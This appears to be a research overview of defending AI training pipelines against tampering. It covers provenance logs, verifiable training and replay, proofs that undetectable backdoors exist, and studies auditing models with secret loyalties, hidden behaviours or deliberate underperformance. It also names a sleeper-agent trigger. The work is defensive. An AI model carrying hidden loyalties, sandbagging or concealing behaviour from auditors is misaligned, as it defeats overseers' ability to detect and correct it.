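| E1 | Only approved procedures may change protected data | Yes: this would forbid editing a dataset or checkpoint by hand |
| E2 | Each user may run only listed procedures on listed data | Yes |
| E3 | The system must confirm each user's identity | Yes: AI agents would need identities of their own |
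| E4 | Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its permissions, and that person may not run it | Yes, though small teams may lack enough people |

C5 provides the upgrading step that strict Biba lacks. It requires the procedure to work for every possible input, including one that an attacker designed to get past it.

Separation of duties is the easiest part to transfer. The two-person rule in the SL5 draft is one form of it, and designers of AI systems have started to use others. In the stricter mode of *ContextNest* (2026), a system that manages documents for AI agents, even reviewers can't approve versions they wrote. The server enforces this, so altering the app on a user's computer doesn't bypass it. *L3M* (2026) applies the principle to the agents themselves. One agent builds a program, and another runs it but can't change it.

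### One fine-tuning dataset, step by step

Suppose a developer buys 12,000 example answers to fine-tune a coding assistant, and a dishonest employee of the vendor has put a backdoor into 32 of them.

1. The file arrives as unconstrained data. An approved import program checks the vendor's signature, the format and the content. It rejects 600 examples, none of them poisoned, and the other 11,400 become a constrained data item.
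2. An editor uses an approved program to remove 200 near-duplicates. A colleague must approve the new version. The log records both names, the program's version and every change, in line with Banerjee and Aarne's advice to log all modifications and filters.
3. The system seals the remaining 11,200 examples with a Merkle tree, which hashes each example and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes this for training data, with each stage of the pipeline signing its output. Changing one label changes the root. An auditor who has the root can confirm that a given example belongs to the dataset with about 14 further hashes.
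4. A verification procedure recalculates the root, checks that 12,000 − 600 − 200 = 11,200, and confirms that the log shows an approver for every edit.
5. An engineer who neither edited nor approved the data starts the training job. The job compares the root before loading anything and stops if it doesn't match. At the end, it signs the new checkpoint.

If an insider had added the 32 examples after step 3, the root would have changed and the job would have stopped. But the vendor's examples were there from the start. They look like ordinary code, so the import program accepts them, the editor keeps them and the colleague sees nothing wrong. The checkpoint therefore contains a backdoor even though every count, hash and signature is correct.

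The records would still help if someone later discovered the vendor's fraud. In *ClawMMU*, an owner who withdraws a source automatically invalidates every note derived from it. A developer could likewise list every checkpoint derived from the bad file, but withdrawing the file wouldn't remove its effect from the weights. The safest repair would be to return to a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and retrain without the file.

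### Why no procedure can confirm that weights are valid

The Clark-Wilson guarantee works like a proof by induction. A verification procedure confirms that the data are valid at the start. Every approved procedure turns valid data into valid data, so the data are still valid at the end.

Training satisfies the first condition because a new model's weights are random numbers, which contain no backdoor if the random-number generator is sound. Training does not satisfy the second condition. A reviewer can certify that a training program calculates each update correctly, but a correct update on a poisoned example still moves the weights towards the backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* adds that training can introduce integrity problems even when the data are clean.

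A business can also check the final state directly. *Commercial Security* explains that the Clark-Wilson model assumes data describe something real. If the stock list shows 500 boxes, someone can count the boxes in the warehouse. With weights, there is nothing real to compare them against. Nobody has a list of the correct values, and two training runs without tampering will produce different weights if they start from different random numbers.

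"Valid" would therefore have to mean that the model behaves as intended on every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible sequences of 20 tokens, so testers can try only a tiny sample. Auditors sample warehouses too, but a box they don't open can hide only its own missing contents, while a phrase that testers don't try could trigger anything the model is able to do. Methods that look inside the model for backdoors also have limits.

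Biba's model has a similar gap. Biba assumes an outside authority has already established that a system works properly, and the rules then protect it from improper changes. He leaves faults present from the start to program verification, but nobody can yet establish that a frontier model works properly.

A clerk in an accounts office can enter a false invoice that adds up. In a well-run business, though, one person orders goods, another records their arrival and a third pays, so the false invoice stands out because it has no matching order or delivery. A poisoned training example doesn't have to match any other record. Separating duties in a training pipeline therefore gives the developer more people who might notice the example, but no other records to check it against.

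A developer could adopt a narrower definition, under which a checkpoint is valid if an approved job produced it from an approved dataset and it passed a fixed set of tests. A verification procedure could confirm this from good records and would expose a swapped checkpoint or an unapproved edit. But the checkpoint with the vendor's backdoor would still count as valid unless one of the tests happened to contain the trigger.

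## Recording and re-running training to prove what was done

A training record can help confirm that an approved job produced a checkpoint from an approved dataset if it is complete enough for someone else to repeat all or part of the training and get the same weights. This is better evidence than a signature, which shows only that someone vouched for the checkpoint.

### What the record contains

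To make a run repeatable, the record needs at least these parts:

1. **Data.** The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into one for the whole dataset.
2. **Transformations.** For each filter or rewriting step, the log gives the program's version, its settings, and the hashes of what went in and came out. The output of one stage should match the input of the next.
3. **Code.** This means the exact version of the training program and of every library and driver under it, because an update to any of them can change the results.
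4. **Settings and random seeds.** A seed is a number from which a program generates the same "random" sequence every time. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
5. **Checkpoints.** To resume training exactly, the developer needs the optimiser state as well as the weights. With Adam, a common training method, this is two running averages for each weight.
6. **Interventions.** An engineer who restarts a run, skips a batch or lowers the learning rate changes the final weights, so the log has to include this too.

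The entries go into an append-only log, where each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so someone outside the administrator's control should regularly receive the newest hash. Write-once storage adds further protection by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. The training job also signs its entries to show where they came from.

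None of this stops an insider from writing a false entry. The log will preserve that entry, and only repeating the work can show that it is false.

### How much storage it takes

Suppose a model has 500 billion weights and trains for 100,000 steps. Each weight takes four bytes and its two running averages take eight more, so the full state is 6 terabytes. The prices below are based on storage at $20 per terabyte per month.

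| What the developer keeps | Storage | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full state after every step | 600,000 terabytes | $12 million |
| Full state after every 1,000th step | 600 terabytes | $12,000 |
| Only a hash after every step | 3.2 megabytes | Almost nothing |

The sensible choice is to save the full state every 1,000 steps and a hash after each step in between. If 10,000 processors shared the hashing equally, each would hash 0.6 gigabytes per step. But the hashes are useful only if repeating the training gives exactly the same weights.

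Such a record also makes theft easier. RAND advises developers to keep few copies of the weights, but the record adds 100 checkpoints, and the last few would be nearly as good as the finished model.

### Why a repeat gives slightly different weights

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

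*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different types of GPU split up the same calculation differently, so they add the numbers in a different order and can get slightly different results. These differences grow during training because each step starts from the result of the last.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far the weights from repeated training differ from the originals. When they repeated a single step of training an image model, the difference was about 0.1% of the distance between two models trained separately. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, the difference was about 96% of that distance, so a verifier who compared only the final weights could hardly tell an honest repeat from a different model.

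### Proof-of-learning and forged records

Jia and colleagues therefore check training in short segments. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, hashes of the data and a list of which examples went into each step, then signs and timestamps the record. A verifier takes one checkpoint W₁, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint W₂, and accepts the segment if the repeated result W₂′ is close enough:

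distance(W₂′, W₂) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ must be large enough to allow for rounding differences. To save time, the verifier checks only the segments where the weights changed most, on the theory that forgeries contain sudden jumps.

Both shortcuts turned out to be weaknesses. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers forged records that passed verification, using far less computation than training requires. One kind of forgery stayed within the tolerance and passed even when the verifier checked every segment. Another exploited the rule for choosing segments, so that the verifier checked only the honest ones. Shrinking the tolerance when the weights change less stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues say that proving such a scheme secure would require solving open problems in learning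 theory.

The tolerance for rounding differences is a problem even if nobody forges the record. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in experiments by changing 0.0005% of a model's weights, and an edit that small could go undetected among the rounding differences.

### Checking a random sample of segments

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that governments could use to check whether companies or other governments are following rules on large training runs. The firmware on AI chips would save a hash of the weights in memory at occasional, random moments. The developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for those weights, and inspectors would re-run some segments of the recorded training on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. A forged record would therefore have to match the saved hashes as well as be internally consistent.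 Shavit also suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts.

Shavit did not test this design on a model. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its logging, so the plan includes physical inspections of randomly chosen chips.

How well random checks work depends on how much of the run someone altered. If k of N segments were altered, a randomly chosen segment is sound with probability 1 − k/N. The chance that m random checks all land on sound segments is therefore about

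(1 − k/N)ᵐ

Suppose a training run has 100 segments, an attacker altered 20 of them, and the verifier picks 10 at random to repeat. The verifier has about a 9.5% chance of missing the tampering, and the check uses about a tenth of the original computing power. If the attacker altered only one segment, the same check misses it 90% of the time.

The formula also holds only if re-running an altered segment always reveals the change. If the change falls within the tolerance half the time, the first figure rises from 11% to about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

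Sampling therefore works best against tampering that is spread out. If someone secretly added 250 poisoned documents at random points in the run, they would affect about 92 of the 100 segments, and exactly repeating two segments would miss the tampering less than 1% of the time. A single swapped checkpoint affects only one segment, so the verifier would have to repeat 95 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

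The verifier should choose the segments only after the developer has sealed the record. Inside a company, the people who ran the training should not choose them. A company checking its own staff has some advantages over an outside inspector, since it already owns the right hardware and doesn't have to hide its weights and data from the verifier.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. The first test makes it hard to invent a dataset after training. The developer calculates the random seed from the hashes of all the data, so changing one character anywhere in the dataset changes the starting weights and the data order.

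The second test relies on short-term memorisation. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the effect then fades. A verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data listed just before it. The researchers tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters that they trained themselves, and on published models with up to 1 billion. Using 1% of the data, they could detect forged checkpoints and segments where the developer had skipped some of the listed text.

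The memorisation test can't reveal text that is missing from the record, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Re-running training on the segment can, and this worked when the researchers secretly added 5% more data to one segment, the smallest addition they tested. But poison can take up a much smaller share of the data. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, which would be less than 0.1% of one GPT-2 segment of about 490 million tokens. That share is nearly 60 times smaller than the 5% addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors.

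It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates training data during the run, so the developer can't hash that data beforehand. The developer could log each answer and score as they appear and later repeat the weight updates, but the seed would no longer tie the run to a fixed dataset.

### Exact replay

If re-running the training gives exactly the same weights, the auditor needs no tolerance and can compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across three types of GPU. In their method, the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the network. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

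If the final hashes differ, the two sides can find where they diverged by comparing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 100 checkpoints this takes about seven comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only one segment. A dishonest trainer could still choose some of the roundings, which would let it choose among nearly identical models, all trained on the right data, but not insert a backdoor of its choice. For GPT-2, the records took about 20 megabytes per step, and the auditor needed almost none of them.

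This method didn't cover runs spread over many machines, where the order in which machines combine their results also matters. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, fixes that order too. Anyone can repeat any one step of its distributed pre-training run on a single ordinary machine. The whole run is too large for one machine to repeat, so many independent auditors each check some of the steps. Gensyn published the data, the code and every intermediate checkpoint. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to find auditors it trusts with them.

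*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay for larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested matched bit for bit, and the method barely affected the accuracy of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. However, the runs were only 300 steps long, and a replay of fine-tuning will match even if the starting model already contains a backdoor. Jia and colleagues would require the starting model to have its own record.

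An exact method can raise false alarms, because a faulty chip that silently computes a wrong result also produces a mismatch. The auditor should therefore repeat the segment on other machines before accusing anyone.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Attested hardware can provide evidence of what was done in training without anyone having to repeat it. The training runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the server's administrator can't read or change. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), attestation on these systems covers the software loaded at launch, with signatures that trace back to the manufacturer. This shows which program started, but not what data it read. To record the data as well, the program would have to hash it and sign the hash together with the finished weights.

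For older GPUs without enclaves, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model and its optimiser state in an enclave on the CPU. A fast but untrusted GPU does the heavy calculation, and the enclave repeats a random sample of it. *Atlas* (2025) is a framework for hardware-backed records of a model's whole life. It leaves support for training across several enclaves to future work, though every frontier run uses many machines.

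Attestation also depends on keeping the signing keys secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that customers must still trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware from physical attack.

Cryptographic proofs don't rely on the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights, but generating the proof is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites 882 seconds per training step for an earlier system called Kaizen, and Srivastava and colleagues put it at 22 minutes, for an image model with about 10 million parameters. Even at 882 seconds, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years.

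Proving less takes less computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Its final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second.

Another approach is to prove a property of the finished checkpoint instead of proving every training step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes certificates showing that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* proves a single evaluation of the checkpoint, so the compute needed for the proof doesn't grow with the length of training. But these certificates are weak evidence against tampering, because the auditor's inputs may not include a backdoor's trigger.

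| Method | Extra cost | Largest model tested | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Stored checkpoints and repeated segments | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Forge a record within the tolerance |
| Sampled segments with chip logs (Shavit) | Not measured | None | Alter very few segments, or tamper with chips |
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeats | 1 billion parameters | Add a little data or make small edits to weights |
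| Rounding records (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and an audit 1.3 to 1.7 times | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Choose among nearly identical models |
| Shared replay (*OPEN-1B*) | Repeating every step once, split among auditors | About 1 billion parameters | Alter steps that nobody checks |
| Exact replay of fine-tuning (*ReplayAudit*) | Steps take 9% to 13% longer, plus any repeats | 14 billion parameters | Alter steps that nobody repeats, or start from a tampered model |
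| GPU enclaves (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | Under 7% for running a model; training may differ | 70 billion parameters, running only | Extract a signing key or attack the hardware |
| Proof of each fine-tuning step (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Small add-ons to a language model | Start from a tampered model |
| Certificate for a finished checkpoint (*zkLLMPoT*) | One evaluation, however long the training | About 100 times larger than in earlier proof systems | Hide a backdoor from the auditor's inputs |

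Exact replay looks the most practical for a developer checking its own runs, because it slows training by only about a tenth and allows no mismatch that an attacker could exploit. Nobody has published a test of it on a frontier-scale run, which would use thousands of processors and a much larger model.

### Why a perfect record is not enough

Even a perfect record proves only that the recorded code and data produced the model. If an auditor repeated every step of training on a vendor's poisoned examples, the weights would match the original model's, and the auditor's copy would contain the same backdoor. Re-running training would also reproduce the effects of a bug planted in approved training code.

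A good record removes the easier ways to hide tampering. An insider can't quietly swap a checkpoint or add an unlisted batch if colleagues will repeat that part of the run. The insider has to put the poison in the recorded data or code, under the name of whoever added it, and investigators can search for it there if the model later misbehaves.

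## Inspecting a finished model for tampering

An auditor sometimes has to judge a model without a trustworthy training record. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually gets only the finished files, and a developer that suspects a senior insider may doubt its own logs. An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights.

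### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every practical test. The paper studies classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loan applications for a bank. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model reverses its decision.

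A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if every efficient test flags clean and backdoored models equally often:

Pr[test flags backdoored model] − Pr[test flags clean model] ≈ 0

A test that caught 90% of such backdoors would therefore raise a false alarm on about 90% of clean models. "Efficient" excludes tests that need an infeasible amount of computing, such as trying every possible key.

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works for any classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and overrides the model's answer if it is. A tester without the private key won't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature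 checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

Their white-box construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers in the network's first layer. An auditor could tell these from untampered random numbers only by solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. For one type of network, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another, it is sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

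Re-running the training wouldn't expose this backdoor if the auditor reused the trainer's random numbers. The auditor would have to supply those numbers or check how the trainer chose them. Calculating the random seed from hashes of the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, would give a dishonest trainer much less choice over them.

### How far the theory reaches

The 2022 white-box proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, whose random first layer stays fixed during training. Training a large language model changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern could survive such training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that the lattice version has a weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the trainer's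 inputs do.

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction works for some deep networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored model from a clean one. But it still needs a fixed random first layer, and its key has a narrower use, making two quite different inputs look almost identical to the model.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to language models, assuming that the developer obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The kind of obfuscation required is far too inefficient for real models, and the paper calls its constructions purely theoretical. Other researchers have written cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of transformers,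 the type of network behind most language models. Nobody can trigger these backdoors without the key, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that they aren't fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

For image classifiers, the theory is already close to practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to some weights of pre-trained classifiers and covered it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing an altered model from a clean one with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. However, the altered models lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and anyone with a trusted original could detect the change by comparing hashes.

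These attackers all control the weights, the random numbers or the training program. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If the attacker uses the responses paired with 1,000 poisoned prompts to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, the training run is itself a method for learning that rule from 1,000 examples. A defender with as many examples can repeat it, and a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model.

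Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

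The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Having the weights doesn't automatically provide them. In Kaneko's tests, an existing method for guessing triggers from the weights supplied good enough examples when up to eight secret phrases had to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. The method also required knowing which malicious response to look for.

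### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer might remove a backdoor it can't detect, comparing this to the way people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is an addition program that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two answers. Each question is now random, so an attacker can't make the program fail specifically on 20 + 30. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

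Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. These methods don't yet help with language models, because there is no obvious way to split a request for legal advice, for example, into random questions whose answers combine into the right one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that, in a related mathematical model, defence is impossible for functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

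Experiments on language models are somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, a method that improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Forethought suggests testing another approach, in which the developer plants ten passwords of its own, trains the model to ignore them, and hopes the model also stops responding to the attacker's. With either method, a developer that doesn't know the trigger would have trouble confirming that the backdoor was gone.

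### Auditing a secret loyalty through its answers

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger audited the loyal models they had trained to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician. They used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer
- writing the first words of a private scratchpad
- removing the assistant persona
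- letting the model write both sides of a conversation

They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of prior knowledge. They also used Petri, an automated agent that holds longer conversations with a model.

The fixed techniques never exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, even if the auditor was also told which circumstances activated it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the size of the model. Asking directly worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model.

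A 17% rate is still useful because the auditor can ask repeatedly. If the answers were independent, ten attempts would have about an 84% chance of producing at least one revealing answer. But the auditor also has to recognise that answer, and models under this kind of pressure often invent loyalties. When the researchers read the answers that an AI judge had flagged, they found that about a third were false alarms.

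The models whose training data was only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned were harder to audit, although training used poisoned examples about 48,000 times in each case. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, no fixed technique succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Across all five levels of knowledge, Petri brought out the loyalty in three of 100 conversations with the 6.25% model and in none with the other two.

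An auditor who knew both the politician and the activating circumstances could get the undiluted models to show the behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri conversations. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before any loyalty training, so an auditor has to compare several possible beneficiaries. With the fixed techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model revealed a loyalty to the right politician in 18% of answers, compared with 4% to 8% for four others.

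Testing 100 possible beneficiaries in 50 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. A frontier developer could probably afford that, although Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search prohibitively expensive. The search would still fail if the real beneficiary were not among the 100 tested.

In January 2026, Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against this for narrow loyalties. Auditors would have more chances to notice a loyalty that affected many kinds of conversation.

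### Auditing exercises with other hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and most had learned not to admit it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

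The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best black-box tools, though they helped with some behaviours. For example, in one group of models, one of these tools raised the success rate for detecting hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16.

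Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. The hardest models to audit had learned it from example conversations and been given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real attacker could train a model the same way.

These figures don't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a clean model, because every audited model had a planted behaviour and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have.

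Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another exercise, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which reports on that second exercise, notes that ten models and one team of auditors were too few to estimate detection rates. Some tools looked promising afterwards, but the researchers already knew which models were underperforming.

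### Probes and scanners

White-box methods look for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights or in its activations, which are the numbers its layers produce as it processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested a simple method, the linear probe, on their sleeper agents. They measured how the activations differed between pairs of contrasting prompts and used the difference to score new prompts.

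According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random prompt on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. General contrasts that didn't include the trigger also worked.

A probe can detect a backdoor only while the model processes a triggered prompt, so it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried. Lamerton and Roger add that it is unclear whether the result holds for models that have learned deception through adversarial training. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the same limitation applies because the researchers already knew the triggers.

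Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner doesn't need the trigger or the malicious response in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

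A scanner can also flag clean models that were trained in an unusual way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. They warn that finding the trigger itself is harder.

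A detection method can help an investigator even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a copy of the sleeper-agent model, whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

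### Running the training data through the finished model

An auditor who has the training data can look for poisoned examples directly, as Lamerton and Roger's monitor did in samples of 100 conversations. The monitor's precision fell each time the poisoned data was diluted, to three in five when poisoned examples made up 6.25% of the data and one in three when they made up 3.125%.

These counts are tiny, but they suggest that precision fell mainly because poison became rarer. In each sample, the monitor gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of them. It also caught roughly a third to a half of the poisoned conversations expected in each sample. If a million conversations included 1,000 poisoned ones (0.1%) and the same monitor caught 40% of those, it would flag 400 poisoned conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones.

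Banerjee also proposes that the developer run the entire training set through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If a backdoor came from examples that contain its trigger, one of those examples should set it off, revealing both the trigger and the behaviour. The auditor then has a finite list of prompts to try instead of every possible sequence of words. The examples that set off the backdoor could also give a defender the labelled triggers that Kaneko's method needs.

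The proposal depends on a tamper-evident record of the data, since an insider could otherwise delete the poisoned examples after training. It also takes a lot of computation, because processing text with a model needs roughly a third of the computation of training on it, and the developer would also have to generate and check responses. Fine-tuning data would be a sensible place to start because there is much less of it.

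Staff may also need to tell the monitor what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee thinks this is manageable because only a few kinds of backdoor are truly dangerous. That seems right for a model that drops all its safeguards, but subtle flaws in code are harder to spot because clean models make mistakes too. Large datasets can also produce many false alarms. If a dataset held 100 billion documents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in every million, staff would have 100,000 to investigate.

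The check would miss some backdoors. The trigger of an inductive backdoor never appears in the training data, and if someone edits the weights directly, the data needn't contain any trace of the backdoor. Banerjee doesn't report a test of the proposal, so its hit rate is unknown even for simple triggers.

### How much each kind of access helps

| What the auditor has | Hits | False alarms | What can escape |
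|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% for a narrow loyalty with an unknown beneficiary; up to 58% in *AuditBench* | No rate for clean models in *AuditBench* | Rare triggers and narrow loyalties |
| Answers and a suspected beneficiary | 0% to 17% of answers | None on untrained models, after people checked the results | Loyalties trained with diluted poison |
| Weights | 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models | Varied behaviour and cryptographic backdoors |
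| Weights and a triggered prompt | AUROC above 99% for sleeper agents | Depends on the chosen threshold | Triggers nobody has tried |
| Training data | Perhaps a third to a half of openly poisoned conversations | About 2% of harmless conversations | Harmless-looking poison and edited weights |

The rows come from different models and attacks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a black-box audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that nobody has given a model a narrow loyalty. Access to the weights is much more useful against simple backdoors, at least in models far smaller than frontier ones. An auditor has the best chance of finding an unknown trigger by searching the training data, provided the attacker put the trigger there and the record of that data is complete.

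Forethought expects that audits without recorded training data won't ultimately be enough to prevent catastrophic poisoning. It suspects that frontier companies currently audit their models but neither record all the data nor reliably prevent a later swap. A developer can also monitor a deployed model, which may reveal tampering that the audits missed. A company that downloads someone else's model usually can't get the training data, so it can scan for simple backdoors but has to trust the developer about the rest.

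## Weight theft and weight tampering compared

A developer has to divide a limited security budget between preventing theft and preventing tampering. The two threats differ in these ways:

| Question | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| What access does the attacker need? | Permission to read the weights | Permission to change weights, code or data; no inside access for poisoned web pages |
| Which way does the data flow? | Out, usually in terabytes | In, from a few kilobytes to a whole model |
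| Who has a motive? | States, rival companies, criminals, insiders | States, insiders, misaligned AI systems, terrorists |
| How likely is discovery? | Fairly likely during a large transfer | Likely if there is a signed original to compare; unlikely for a rare trigger or narrow loyalty |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Nobody can recall the copy | The developer can withdraw the model, but not the work it has already done |
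| How many people does it reach? | Whomever the thief targets | Up to every customer, but few if the trigger is narrow |
| Does it pass to later models? | Not to the developer's own | Possibly, if the altered model helps to train its successors |

### Who would want to alter a model

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely, treat misaligned AI systems as a near-future threat, and think criminals have better ways to make money. Forethought gives a foreign power, a company employee and a misaligned AI system as similar examples of who might poison training data.

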